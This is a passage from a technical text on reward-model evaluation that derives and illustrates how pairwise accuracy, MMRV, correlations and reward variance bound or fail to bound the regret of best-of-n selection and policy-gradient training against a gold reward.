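Wen and colleagues wrote accuracy as an integral and solved it numerically instead of using this closed form. They plotted accuracy against the quantity in the last column, $\rho^2$, which is the gold gain divided by the rise in the proxy's score. Regret depends instead on the gold gain as a share of the gain from selecting with the gold reward itself. That share is $\rho$, which is larger than $\rho^2$.

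Under this model, accuracy matters most near chance, where each extra percentage point adds about three points to the share of the gain. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% reduces regret by only about 0.04, because the remaining mistakes are mostly on pairs of nearly equal responses. Viola proves something similar without assuming that gold rewards are normal. When errors are independent and normal with size $\sigma$, the expected regret is at most of order $\sigma^2$ as $\sigma$ shrinks. A small error can only reverse close pairs, so the chance of a wrong pick and the gold reward it loses are both roughly proportional to $\sigma$. In simulations on nine published tables of results, halving $\sigma$ divided the regret by 3.2 on average.

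The formula applies to one prompt at a time. A proxy that is right 90% of the time on half the prompts and 60% on the other half has an average accuracy of 75%. If gold rewards vary equally on all prompts, its share of the gain is 0.63, the average of 0.95 and 0.31, whereas applying the formula to the average accuracy gives 0.71. For a given average accuracy, the share is always lower when accuracy varies between prompts, because the sine curve flattens towards the top. The accuracy must also come from random pairs of the policy's own responses. The same proxy will have a higher accuracy on a benchmark that pairs good answers with obviously bad ones, and using that accuracy in the formula underestimates the regret.

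However, a real proxy's errors need not be random noise. Wen and colleagues found that results for some of their own reward models fell well off the predicted curve, and they suspect other kinds of error in those cases.

### The largest possible regret

Viola asks how large the regret from choosing task by task can be when only the accuracy is known. For best-of-n, the tasks are prompts and the $K$ candidates on each are the $n$ responses. Regret here is a share of the reward scale's full range. It can be as high as

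$$(1-A)\,\frac{K(K-1)}{2},$$

or 1 if that is smaller.

The proof uses the fact that one misordered pair can make best-of-n pick the wrong response. A prompt with $K$ responses has $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. Suppose one response is excellent and all the others are almost worthless. If the proxy ranks just one worthless response above the excellent one and orders every other pair correctly, best-of-n picks that worthless response and loses almost the whole range of the gold reward. In the worst case, each misordered pair causes this loss on a different prompt, so the share of prompts affected is the pairwise error rate multiplied by $K(K-1)/2$.

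With two candidates, regret is at most the error rate. With 4 candidates there are 6 pairs, so an accuracy of 83% is compatible with total loss. With 10 candidates, even 97.8% is compatible with total loss. One benchmark that Viola audits has 32 answers per question, which gives 496 pairs, so the bound rules out no level of regret unless accuracy is above $1 - 1/496$, or about 99.8%. For the bound to limit regret to 5% of the range, accuracy would have to be 99.99%.

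The bound also holds when the policy draws $n$ fresh responses every time. A sample contains $(1-A)\,n(n-1)/2$ misordered pairs on average, and selection can miss the best response only if the sample contains at least one misordered pair.

This is a worst case over every proxy with a given accuracy, including many that nobody would train. In practice, accuracy can limit regret only when combined with other knowledge about the proxy's errors.

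### Weighing mistakes by their cost

Accuracy permits such large losses because a reversed pair counts as one mistake whether the two gold rewards differ by 0.01 or by the full range. Robotics researchers often report a statistic that accounts for the size of the difference, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). It is computed by finding, for each response, the largest difference in gold reward between it and any response it is wrongly ordered against, or zero if there are none, and averaging these values over all responses and prompts.

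If the proxy picks the wrong response to a prompt, it has wrongly ordered that response and the best one, so the number recorded for the best response is at least as large as the regret. If only one response has the highest proxy score, the number recorded for the picked response is also at least that large. Two of the $K$ numbers are then at least as large as the regret, so the regret is at most $K/2$ times their mean, the MMRV. If responses tie for the highest proxy score, only the best response's number is certain to be that large, and the regret is at most $K$ times the MMRV.

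In the four-response example, the gold rewards were 1, 3, 6 and 10. Proxy B reversed the 6 and the 10, a difference of 4, so its MMRV is $(4+4+0+0)/4 = 2$. The limit on its regret is $2 \times 2 = 4$, which equals its actual regret. Proxy A reversed the 1 and the 3, so its MMRV is 1 and the limit is 2, although its actual regret is 0. Both proxies have an accuracy of 83%, which with four candidates allows a regret as large as the entire range of gold rewards, 9.

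Viola derives similar limits for other common statistics. The Kendall and Spearman correlations in this table, like the Pearson correlation, are computed over the responses to all prompts together.

| Statistic | Largest regret with $K$ candidates, as a share of the range | Value that limits regret to 5% with five candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy $A$ | $(1-A)K(K-1)/2$ | at least 99.5% |
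| MMRV $v$, with a single top score | $Kv/2$ | at most 0.02 |
| Pearson correlation $r$ | at most $\sqrt{K(1-r^2)/2}$ | at least 0.99949 |
| Kendall correlation $\tau$ | $K\sqrt{(1-\tau)/2}$ | at least 0.9998 |
| Spearman correlation $r_S$ | $K\sqrt[3]{(1-r_S)/4}$ | at least 0.999996 |

The Pearson limit contains a square root because correlation depends on squared error. A wrong pick that loses a reward of $\ell$ requires a squared error of only about $\ell^2/2$, so a proxy can make many small losses while its correlation stays high. In the MMRV, the penalty for a wrong pick is proportional to the reward lost.

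A related statistic applies when the proxy selects from a subset of a stored pool of responses. It is the largest difference in gold reward among the pairs that the proxy misorders for each prompt, averaged over prompts. Viola proves that this average is the largest regret any choice of subsets can cause, and that subsets of two responses are enough to cause it. In the example, it is 2 for proxy A, 4 for B and 5 for C. Proxy C has no regret when all four responses are available, but its regret is 5 when the policy draws only the responses with gold rewards 1 and 6, which is more than A or B can lose on any subset.

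The MMRV requires numerical gold rewards, which human preference labels don't provide. It also penalises mistakes among poor responses that best-of-n would never return, and Viola constructs a case where this makes the correlation's bound on regret tighter than the MMRV's. A statistic with a tighter worst-case bound also isn't necessarily a better predictor of regret. In Viola's audit of published scores, accuracy followed the actual regret of reward models more closely than the MMRV did.

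Neither accuracy nor the MMRV bounds the loss from choosing a single policy for all prompts, because both depend only on the order within each prompt. Viola proves that this loss is possible even with perfect accuracy, and that its maximum size depends on the gold rewards.

### Errors at the top of the ranking

Viola's worst case requires an unusual set of gold rewards. A more ordinary failure is that a proxy gives very high scores to one type of bad response, such as a confident answer to a question the policy has misread. Suppose the worst 1% of a policy's responses are of this type, and the proxy scores them above all the others but orders every other pair correctly. It then misorders a pair only when exactly one of the two responses is in the worst 1%. This happens with probability $2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99$, so the proxy's accuracy is about 98%.

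Best-of-n returns a bad response whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^n$. In the table below, quality is the win rate against the initial policy.

| n | Chance of returning one of the worst 1% | Win rate, selecting by proxy | Win rate, selecting by gold | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 66% | 67% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 10% | 82% | 91% | 0.21 |
| 100 | 63% | 37% | 99% | 1.27 |
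| 500 | 99% | 1% | 99.8% | 1.97 |

The win rate peaks at an $n$ of about 10 and falls below 50% at about 70, after which a random response would be better. A proxy with the same accuracy but random noise would have a regret of about 0.002 at any $n$. Both proxies have a 2% error rate, but all of the first proxy's errors involve the responses that selection favours.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) built a proxy with this kind of flaw. They generated 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and scored them with a reward model of the same size. For most responses, they set the gold reward equal to the proxy score. For the highest-scoring few per cent, they reversed the relation, so a higher proxy score meant a lower gold reward. Under best-of-n, the gold reward rose and then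 fell as n increased, and it fell more when the reversed part was larger.

When Khalaf and colleagues reversed the top 5% of responses, the proxy's accuracy must have been between 90% and 99.75%, depending on how far the gold rewards of those responses dropped. They compared plain best-of-n with a softer version that picks one of the $n$ responses at random, giving higher probability to those with higher proxy scores. With the best setting, the softer version's expected gold reward was 10% higher when $n$ was about 50 or more. Finding that setting requires some gold scores, so knowing the proxy's accuracy isn't enough.

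They also state a theorem that the expected gold reward under best-of-n changes direction at most once as $n$ grows. This is too general. Suppose the responses that the proxy ranks in the top half are good, except those between the top 1% and the top 0.01%, and all others are bad. Best-of-n then returns a good response 49% of the time at $n = 1$, 92% at $n = 8$, 6% at $n = 500$ and 99% at $n = 50{,}000$. Gao and colleagues reported a real case of this, a puzzling result in which the gold reward fell and then rose again. Someone who stops increasing $n$ at the first peak can therefore miss a higher one.

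### A bound on the loss in win rate

In the example of the worst 1%, the damage depended roughly on $n$ times the share of bad responses. Sriraman and Block turn this into a general bound. They define the pairwise error $\varepsilon$ as the average disagreement between proxy and gold reward on two responses drawn independently from the initial policy. A reversed pair counts as one, and a pair that only one of the rewards treats as a tie counts as a half. Without ties, $\varepsilon$ is $1 - A$.

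The core of their argument is short. Suppose someone draws a fresh response from the initial policy and compares it with the response that best-of-n selected. Judged by the proxy, the selected response wins with probability $n/(n+1)$, because it is the best of its sample. Judged by the gold reward, the outcome differs only if the two rewards disagree about this comparison. For two ordinary responses, that happens with probability $\varepsilon$. Best-of-n makes no response more than $n$ times as likely as it was before, since the response has to turn up in one of $n$ draws. The probability of disagreement therefore grows at most $n$-fold, and the true win rate is at least

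$$\frac{n}{n+1} - n\varepsilon.$$

Selecting by the gold reward would give exactly $n/(n+1)$. Using the proxy instead thus costs at most $n\varepsilon$ in win rate.

The bound also shows why $n$ needs tuning. A larger $n$ raises $n/(n+1)$, but it also multiplies the error. At an accuracy of 98%, the best guarantee is a win rate of at least 74%, at $n = 6$. At 99.5%, it is 86%, at $n = 13$. The best guarantee falls short of a perfect win rate by about $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so reducing the error to a quarter only halves the shortfall. If accuracy is below about 92%, no $n$ gives a guarantee above 50%, which is the win rate of a random response. The proxies that Coste and colleagues trained agreed with held-out labels at most 75% of the time, so for reward models like these the bound guarantees nothing better than random choice, even though selection may work quite well in practice.

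Sriraman and Block's theorem is broader, because it compares best-of-n with any other policy $\pi^*$ and not only with selection by the gold reward. Their proof gives, for every $M$,

$$\text{win-rate regret} \le (M+n)\,\varepsilon + \mathcal{E}_M + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-n/M}.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_M$ is the part of $\pi^*$'s probability that exceeds $M$ times the initial policy's probability. If $\pi^*$ often produces responses that the initial policy almost never produces, $\mathcal{E}_M$ is large, and selecting among the initial policy's responses cannot match $\pi^*$. The exponential is the risk that $n$ draws are too few to contain a response comparable to those of $\pi^*$. Setting $M = n/\log(1/\varepsilon)$ makes that risk negligible, and the choice of $n$ must then balance the error against $\mathcal{E}_M$.

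They also prove that no other selection rule can do much better in the worst case. The result covers any method that draws responses from the initial policy and has access only to their proxy scores. For each such method and any error $\varepsilon$ below one half, there are a proxy, a gold reward and a policy $\pi^*$ for which the method's regret is at least a constant times the smallest value of $M\varepsilon + \mathcal{E}_M$. Best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ matches this lower bound up to a logarithmic factor.

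Someone who can't tune $n$ well can use a proposed variant of best-of-n that returns a random response from the top $1/M$ of the sample instead of the top response. No response then becomes much more than $M$ times as likely, however large the sample is. In the example of the worst 1%, choosing at random from the top tenth gives a bad response about one time in ten, and the win rate settles at 86% for large samples, which is higher than plain best-of-n achieves at any $n$. The variant still requires a choice of $M$, but drawing too many samples no longer does harm.

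### Why the bound fails for expected reward

Most synthetic experiments measure regret, including the NDR, in expected gold reward rather than win rate. Sriraman and Block prove that no bound of this kind exists for expected reward. In their construction, the proxy gives the same top score to a group of responses, so a selection method has no information for choosing among them. The gold reward is zero on a small part of this group, where the method is most likely to choose, and high on the rest. The pairwise error stays small because the misjudged part is small. Multiplying the gold reward by a large constant then makes the loss arbitrarily large without changing the order of any pair.

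That proof relies on rewards without an upper limit, but the bound can fail even when rewards are limited. Suppose one response in 1,000 is worth 1, all the others are worth almost nothing, and the proxy's only mistake is to rank another one in 1,000 above the valuable ones. The proxy then misorders two pairs in a million. Best-of-1,000 selection returns a valuable response 63% of the time with the gold reward but only 23% with the proxy, because the sample often contains an overrated response. The regret, as a fraction of the reward from gold selection, is 0.63 at an accuracy of 99.9998%. The loss in win rate is less than 0.002, since an overrated response still beats almost all the others.

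Viola's bound grows with the square of the number of candidates, while the bound for win rate grows only in proportion to it, because picking the second-best response lowers the win rate very little but may lower the reward by its full range. With 32 responses and a pairwise accuracy of 99.8%, the loss in win rate is at most about 6 percentage points, while the loss in reward can be almost the full range.

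Sriraman and Block point out that earlier work found best-of-n suboptimal because that work judged it by expected reward. They prefer win rate, which is reasonable when the evidence is human comparisons. But a synthetic gold reward has numerical values, and the win-rate bound can't be used to predict regret measured in those values.

### Margins and distances between reward functions

Other results start from the size of the proxy's errors instead of the order of its scores. The errors are usually measured by the squared error, the average of $(r - r_{\text{gold}})^2$. Sriraman and Block show that neither a small squared error nor a small pairwise error implies the other. If a proxy orders responses perfectly, doubling its scores keeps that order but can make the squared error very large. Conversely, when many responses have nearly equal gold rewards, tiny errors can scramble their order.

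Small errors in the reward model do no harm when the best response is much better than the others. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as a margin condition. The probability that a labeller prefers the best response to any alternative must lie within $t$ of one half on at most a share $c\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$ of prompts, where $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 1/2$, halving $t$ halves the limit on this share. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, such prompts become extremely rare.

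Under this condition, the regret from choosing the response with the highest estimated reward is at most a constant times the squared error raised to the power $1/(3-2\alpha)$. Without it, the power is 1/3. If the squared error shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the bound on regret shrinks by a factor of 10 without the condition, about 32 with $\alpha = 1/2$, and close to 1,000 when almost every prompt has a clear winner. The gain doesn't depend on how the reward model was trained.

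Clear winners become less common in best-of-n selection as $n$ grows. With normally distributed gold rewards, the best of two responses leads the other by 1.13 standard deviations on average, but the best of ten leads the second best by only 0.54. A large margin also doesn't guarantee that high pairwise accuracy means low regret. It makes small errors in the scores less likely to change which response wins, but if the proxy does reverse the top pair, a larger margin increases the regret. Viola's worst case has the largest possible margin.

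Squared error also penalizes differences that can't affect any choice, such as a constant added to every score on one prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* therefore subtracts each prompt's average score before measuring the error, and derives a regret bound from what remains. Two earlier distances between reward functions, developed for general reinforcement learning, follow the same principle. EPIC (Gleave et al., 2021) and STARC (Skalse et al., 2024) remove differences that leave the best policy unchanged before comparing the rewards. Both have regret bounds, which Viola describes as proportional to the square root of one minus a correlation. Like the MMRV, both distances require numerical gold rewards.

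### When test data differ from the data in use

All these bounds assume that the error was measured on the prompts and responses that the policy will actually produce. If a test set has a different mix, the error can grow, and there is a simple limit on how much. Let $e(x)$ be the share of pairs that the proxy misorders on prompt $x$, and suppose that no prompt is more than $C$ times as likely in deployment as in the test set. Then

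$$\sum_x p_{\text{deploy}}(x)\,e(x) \;\le\; C \sum_x p_{\text{test}}(x)\,e(x),$$

because each term on the left is at most $C$ times the matching term on the right. The error therefore grows at most $C$-fold.

If coding prompts make up 10% of a test set and 50% of what users ask, with the same mix of prompts inside each category, $C$ is 5. A proxy that is at chance on coding and perfect elsewhere has an accuracy of 95% on the test set and 75% in deployment. Its error grows by the full factor of 5, from 5% to 25%, because all its mistakes are on the prompts that became more common. If the test set is missing a type of prompt that users send, $C$ is infinite and the test gives no guarantee.

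Changes in the responses can reduce accuracy more. A comparison involves two responses, so if each can become up to $C$ times as likely, a pair of independently drawn responses can become up to $C^2$ times as likely. For example, a proxy might order every pair correctly except those within the best tenth of responses, which it orders at random. Two random responses both fall into the best tenth 1% of the time, and the proxy gets half of those pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 99.5%. If optimization then moves the policy entirely into the best tenth, making every response there ten times as likely, accuracy on the new policy's responses falls to 50% and the error rate is exactly 100 times as high.

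The bound for win rate avoids the square because only one of the two responses comes from the optimized policy, while the other comes from the initial policy. Sriraman and Block also allow the opponent to be a different model, as in benchmarks that compare every response with one from a strong reference model. If that model makes no response more than $L$ times as likely as the initial policy does, the part of their bound that comes from the proxy's errors grows by a factor of $L$. If the mix of prompts also changes, that part is multiplied by a second factor for the change in prompts.

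Such factors are modest only if the two distributions are close, and distributions over long texts rarely are. If one model gives each word of a 500-word response a probability just 1% higher than another does, the whole response is about 145 times as likely, and a pair of such responses is about 21,000 times as likely. Sriraman and Block likewise call a fixed limit on these ratios unrealistic for the long outputs of modern models. Policy-gradient training has no such limit, but best-of-n does, because it can't make any response more than $n$ times as likely.

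## Why accuracy alone does not fix regret under policy-gradient training

A proxy that orders every pair of responses correctly has no regret under best-of-n, because its highest-scoring response is always the one with the highest gold reward. The same proxy can still have regret under policy-gradient training, which uses the distances between scores as well as their order. If those distances are very small, the policy hardly changes.

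### How scores change the policy

The simplest policy to analyse is a table with one adjustable number, a logit, for each possible response. A response's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its logit. If training follows the exact gradient of the expected score, the logit of response $y$ changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average score. The logit rises if the response scores above average and falls if it scores below. The change is larger for responses that the policy already gives often.

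Suppose a policy gives each of four responses about 25% of the time, and a fifth, gibberish response once in a billion samples. Two reward models, Wide and Narrow, both rank all five correctly and use the same range of scores.

| Response, best first | Score from Wide | Score from Narrow | Initial change in logit, Wide | Initial change in logit, Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.188 | +0.00375 |
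| Second | 0.50 | 0.99 | +0.063 | +0.00125 |
| Third | 0.00 | 0.98 | −0.063 | −0.00125 |
| Fourth | −0.50 | 0.97 | −0.188 | −0.00375 |
| Gibberish | −1.00 | −1.00 | about 0 | about 0 |

Best-of-n returns the same response with either model, but policy-gradient training takes 50 times as long with Narrow. This is because Narrow uses nearly its whole reward range to separate gibberish from everything else, and the policy almost never writes gibberish.

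Wide and Narrow differ in reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and $\bar r$. It is 0.3125 for Wide and 0.000125 for Narrow. Reward variance also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random responses. High reward variance helps training, whereas noise in the estimated gradient, which is a separate quantity, hinders it.

### Low reward variance slows training

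Razin and colleagues start from the fact that the gradient can't be large when reward variance is small. For the table policy, the squared length of the gradient is the sum of $\pi(y)^2(r(y)-\bar r)^2$ over all responses. Since $\pi(y)^2$ is never larger than $\pi(y)$, this sum is at most the reward variance.

A small gradient at the start wouldn't matter if it grew quickly. They rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the policy can't leave the flat region quickly. For a table policy with one training prompt and scores between −1 and 1, the time needed to raise the expected reward by $\gamma$ is at least

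$$\frac{2\,(1 - e^{-\gamma/2})}{\sqrt{\text{reward variance}}}.$$

Time is the number of gradient steps multiplied by the step size. The minimum time for a gain of 0.5 is 0.8 with Wide and 40 with Narrow. This limit applies whether the gain is measured by the gold reward or by the proxy's own score.

Their main theorem covers policies that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as real language models do. For these policies, the minimum time grows as the inverse cube root of the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum ten times as long. The theorem shows how the minimum depends on variance, but it isn't useful for predicting actual training times because the formula also divides by eight times the square of the maximum response length, which is about two million for responses of up to 512 tokens. The formula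 also contains a term for how strongly the weights affect the network's outputs. If this term grew a lot during training, it could offset a low reward variance, but Razin and colleagues saw no sign of this in practice.

Multiplying all of Narrow's scores by 50 would make training with it as fast as with Wide on this prompt, but would make the updates 50 times too large on any prompt where Narrow already spreads its scores. Razin and colleagues tried simple rescaling in preliminary experiments, and it didn't change their results. They point out that when reward variance is low, an estimated gradient may be mostly noise, which rescaling amplifies. Another likely reason is that their optimizer, Adam, adapts its steps to the size of recent gradients and so cancels much of any uniform rescaling. GRPO usually rescales each prompt separately, dividing its scores by their standard deviation, but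 the theorem doesn't cover this step.

They suggest training reward models to leave larger margins between good and bad responses, or combining several reward models so that a flat region in one matters less. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) takes the reward model as given and proposes a variant of GRPO that increases reward variance during training.

A penalty on KL divergence makes the spread of scores matter even without a time limit. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, the ideal policy multiplies each response's initial probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the response's score. At $\lambda = 0.05$, the value Razin and colleagues used, a policy trained on Wide would eventually give the best response almost every time. A policy trained on Narrow would give it only 33% of the time, however long training lasted.

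### An inaccurate reward model can be faster

A reward model can have high accuracy without high reward variance, and vice versa. Razin and colleagues prove that for any initial tabular policy and any target gain $\gamma$, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to reach the target, and an almost wholly inaccurate one with which training reaches it quickly.

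The slow model works like Narrow. The fast one gives a high score to a single good response, whose gold reward is more than $\gamma$ above the policy's average. It gives all the others much lower scores and ranks them in reverse order. It is therefore right only about pairs that include the good response, so with 1,000 possible responses its accuracy is at most 0.2%. If the KL penalty is small, the policy still moves to the good response in a time of at most a constant divided by that response's initial probability.

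The full theorem allows almost any pair of accuracies, measured on any distribution of pairs. At nearly every level of accuracy, some reward models are fast and others are slow. Like Viola's worst cases for best-of-n, the theorem shows only what accuracy doesn't rule out. Nobody would train a reward model that ranks 999 responses backwards, and the theorem doesn't imply that accurate reward models tend to be slow.

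### The best reward model depends on the initial policy

Reward variance is an average over the policy's own responses, so the same reward model can have high variance with one policy and low variance with another. Suppose A and B are equally good responses to a prompt. One reward model scores A at 1 and everything else at −1, and another does the same for B. The policy gives A 10% of the time, B once in a million times, and many other responses with a small probability each.

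With the first reward model, the solution to the training equation has A reaching a probability of 90% after about 13 units of time. With the second, B takes about 500,000 units to get there. For a policy that starts out giving B 10% of the time and A once in a million, the times are reversed, although both policies start with the same expected gold reward and the reward models are the same. Razin and colleagues use this construction to prove that no ranking of reward models can be right for every initial policy. A leaderboard that gives each reward model one score therefore can't predict regret for every policy, even if its labels contain no mistakes.

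### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Reward variance describes a reward model's scores as a whole, while Shang and colleagues study how each individual error affects the gold reward. Their conclusion, which follows from the rate formula above, is that an error matters only if it changes which responses gain probability. That depends on whether the misscored response scores above the policy's average and how often the policy gives it.

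| Error in the proxy | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful | The policy can end up giving the bad response |
| A common bad response gets a middling score | Harmful | The policy can stall at that response |
| A response gets a wrong score that is below the policy's initial average | Usually benign | The response loses probability anyway |
| A response that the initial policy almost never gives gets a wrong score | Benign | The response is too rare to affect the gradient |
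| A common mediocre response gets a low score | Can be beneficial | The policy avoids stalling at that response |

An error in a proxy score that is below the policy's average proxy score stays harmless because exact gradient training never lowers that average, so the response stays below it. Proxy A in the earlier four-response example makes this kind of error by reversing the two worst responses. The exception is a low score for the best response, which works against the response that training should make more likely. Shang and colleagues build a modified accuracy measure that ignores most errors in below-average scores.

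The guarantee for rare responses weakens quickly as training continues. Suppose the proxy is wrong by one point on a group of rare responses and right on all others. If the group's initial probability is below about one in a million, one unit of training a table policy on the proxy gives almost the same policy as training on the gold reward, with probabilities that differ by at most 1% in total. For two units, the proof requires an initial probability below one in 20 billion. These limits are very cautious, but an error that is harmless in a short run can still cause harm if training continues.

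### How training stalls at a mediocre response

Beneficial errors can make regret negative. Shang and colleagues illustrate how with five responses. The best has a gold reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1. In one version, the initial policy gives the best response 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% and each bad one 15%, so the average gold reward is zero.

When the policy trains on the gold reward itself, the logit of the best response rises at a rate of $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$. The logit of the mediocre response rises at $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, eight times as fast, because the policy gives that response ten times as often. Since probabilities sum to one, the probability of the best response falls even though its logit is rising. By the time the bad responses have almost disappeared, the policy nearly always gives the mediocre one. The average reward is then close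 to 0.8, only 0.2 below the reward of the best response, which the policy hardly ever gives.

Under these equations, the probability of the best response drops from 5% to about 0.02% before it recovers, and it takes about 35,000 units of time to reach 90%. If a proxy instead wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, like the bad ones, the best response is the only one above average. Its probability then rises from the start and reaches 90% in less than 20 units.

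Initial reward variance doesn't explain the difference, because training is slower under the gold reward even though its initial variance is higher (0.82, compared with 0.19 under the proxy). The variance under the gold reward collapses later, as the policy concentrates on the mediocre response. When the policy gives that response 99% probability and the best response 1%, the variance is 0.0004. Measuring reward variance only before training can therefore miss this kind of stall.

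By the theorem, the extra time needed under the gold reward can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. Let $p$ be its initial probability. The time to come close to the maximum reward is at least of order $p^{-14/13}$ with the gold reward and at most of order $p^{-1}$ with the proxy. The difference between the two grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, but their ratio grows slowly, doubling only when $p$ becomes about 8,000 times smaller. The theorem's conditions are also strict. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, they require $p$ to be below about one in a million and the bad responses to have a total probability between 4% and 8%. The example above meets neither condition and still stalls, so the effect also occurs in cases the proof doesn't cover.

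Whether the error is beneficial also depends on how similar the responses are. In a table policy, changing one response's logit doesn't affect any other. Shang and colleagues also analyse policies in which related responses share weights. If the changes that favour the mediocre response work against the best one, the stall lasts even longer. If the two responses are alike, learning the mediocre one can help the policy reach the best one, and a low score for the mediocre response can stop the policy from ever reaching it. Mediocre and excellent answers to the same question often share a lot, so a developer can't safely assume that marking down mediocre answers will help.

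### What the proofs assume

Both analyses assume exact gradients and extremely small steps, but real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses per prompt. Sampling probably makes rare responses even harder to learn, because a response must be sampled before its score can have any effect.

The cube-root bound applies to realistic language models, but the comparisons between fast and slow reward models need simpler policies. Razin and colleagues use tabular policies. Shang and colleagues use policies whose logits are linear in the weights and consider only a single prompt, so their analysis leaves out any effect that training on one prompt has on another.

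The theorems about speed all concern the time needed to reach a given reward, so they matter only when the training budget is limited. In practice it is limited, and developers commonly make only a few passes over the prompts.

### Why regret depends on the training budget

Both trained policies in the NDR are usually still changing when training stops, so the regret depends on how long training runs. In the example with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the regret changes as follows.

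| Training time | Gold reward after training on gold | Gold reward after training on the proxy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | −0.02 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.93 | −0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.25 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

After 5 units of training, the same proxy gives a worse result than no training. After 20 units it gives a better result than the gold reward, and in the end the two are equal. Under best-of-4 with the same initial policy, the proxy's regret is 0.81. Most sets of four samples don't contain the best response, and selection then suffers from the same error that helps policy-gradient training, which is that the proxy doesn't separate the mediocre response from the bad ones.

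In this example, the proxy falls behind at first and overtakes the gold reward later. Regret can also be negative from the start, when the gold reward has lower variance than the proxy. A proxy trained on gold labels learns only the order of the responses and may spread its scores more widely than the gold model. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, training on some proxies raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself during the first passes over the data.

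Low regret can mean either that the proxy is good or that training on the gold reward was slow. Two proxies can also change rank if training continues. So a regret measured under policy-gradient training applies only to the combination of proxy, initial policy and training budget used.

### Why accuracy still matters in long runs

Razin and colleagues argue that accuracy still matters because accurate reward models are usually less prone to overoptimization. They add that a less accurate model can do better in a short training run by raising the gold reward faster.

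For a table policy trained on a proxy, both effects appear in one formula. The expected gold reward changes at the rate

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)\big(r_{\text{gold}}(y)-\bar r_{\text{gold}}\big).$$

Training on a response raises the gold reward when the proxy and gold rewards agree on whether the response is above or below average, and lowers it when they disagree. The gold reward changes faster when the proxy's scores are more spread out, so widely spread but wrong scores lower it quickly.

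As training continues, regret depends less on how fast the policy improves and more on which response it settles on. Without a KL penalty, a table policy eventually settles on the response with the highest proxy score, so its final gold reward is that response's gold reward. Suppose the initial policy has a gold reward of 0, the best response has 1, and the fast, inaccurate model from the theorem gives its high score to a response with 0.3. Training on this model soon raises the policy's gold reward to 0.3, where it stays, so the regret is 0.7 against a gold run that has reached the best response. A perfectly accurate model with a low reward variance would have a regret near 1 at first and near 0 in the end.

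Errors that were benign at the start can also begin to matter in long runs. If a bad response has the only high score, it takes over the policy even if the policy initially produces it once in a million samples. This takes the same 500,000 units of time that response B needed above. It can happen much sooner in a real language model, because responses share weights and making one more likely also affects similar ones. Accuracy measured on the initial policy's responses would barely change because of such an error, since a response that rare almost never appears in a test pair.

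## Experiments in which ten reward models take turns as the gold reward

The proofs show that an accurate proxy can have high regret, but they don't show how often this happens with trained reward models. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models and used each in turn as the gold reward for the other nine. More accurate proxies usually had lower regret, but proxies with similar accuracy could have quite different regrets.

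### How ten models give 90 comparisons

All ten reward models started from the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. The training data came from eight public preference datasets, some labeled by people and some by GPT-4. Wen and colleagues kept only single-turn conversations and removed duplicate prompts and very long texts. They also balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses, which makes it harder for a reward model to succeed by just preferring longer text. About 105,000 pairs remained for training and 7,000 for validation.

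Wen and colleagues designed the ten models to differ only in label quality. For each model, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a different share of the training pairs, selected at random. For example, one model was trained with no labels swapped and another with 15% swapped.

They then optimized the same Llama 3 model against each reward model, once by best-of-n with n = 1,280 and once by PPO without a KL penalty. The prompts were the 2,733 left in RewardBench after filtering. Best-of-n alone required about 35 million reward scores. They measured accuracy on the same prompts, using the benchmark's own response pairs.

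Each method produces only ten optimized policies, but every reward model can score all of them. A smaller example with three reward models and invented numbers shows how this works.

| Policy optimized against | Gain according to P | Gain according to Q | Gain according to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Q | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| R | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

If P is the gold reward, optimizing P gains 2.0 and optimizing Q gains 1.6, so Q has an NDR of 0.8 and a regret of 0.2. If Q is the gold reward, optimizing Q gains 1.5 and optimizing P gains 0.9, so P has a regret of 0.4. Three policies give six regrets in this way, and ten policies give 90.

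Reward model P has the same accuracy against Q as Q has against P, because the pairs they agree on are the same. The 90 regrets therefore correspond to at most 45 different accuracies. If the models differed only by normal noise, the two best-of-n regrets for P and Q would also be equal. When the regrets differ, as in the table, accuracy can't explain the difference.

Unlike the proxies in the procedure of Gao and colleagues, these proxies didn't learn from the gold model's labels. In half of the 90 comparisons, the gold model's training data had more swapped labels than the proxy's, so the proxy was penalized for disagreeing with a model trained on worse data. This is legitimate, since regret is always relative to the chosen gold reward. But the experiment compares reward models of the same size and similar training, so it doesn't simulate how a weak model falls short of a much stronger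 one.

### How well accuracy predicted regret

These are the correlations between accuracy and the NDR, together with the mean reciprocal rank.

| Statistic | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
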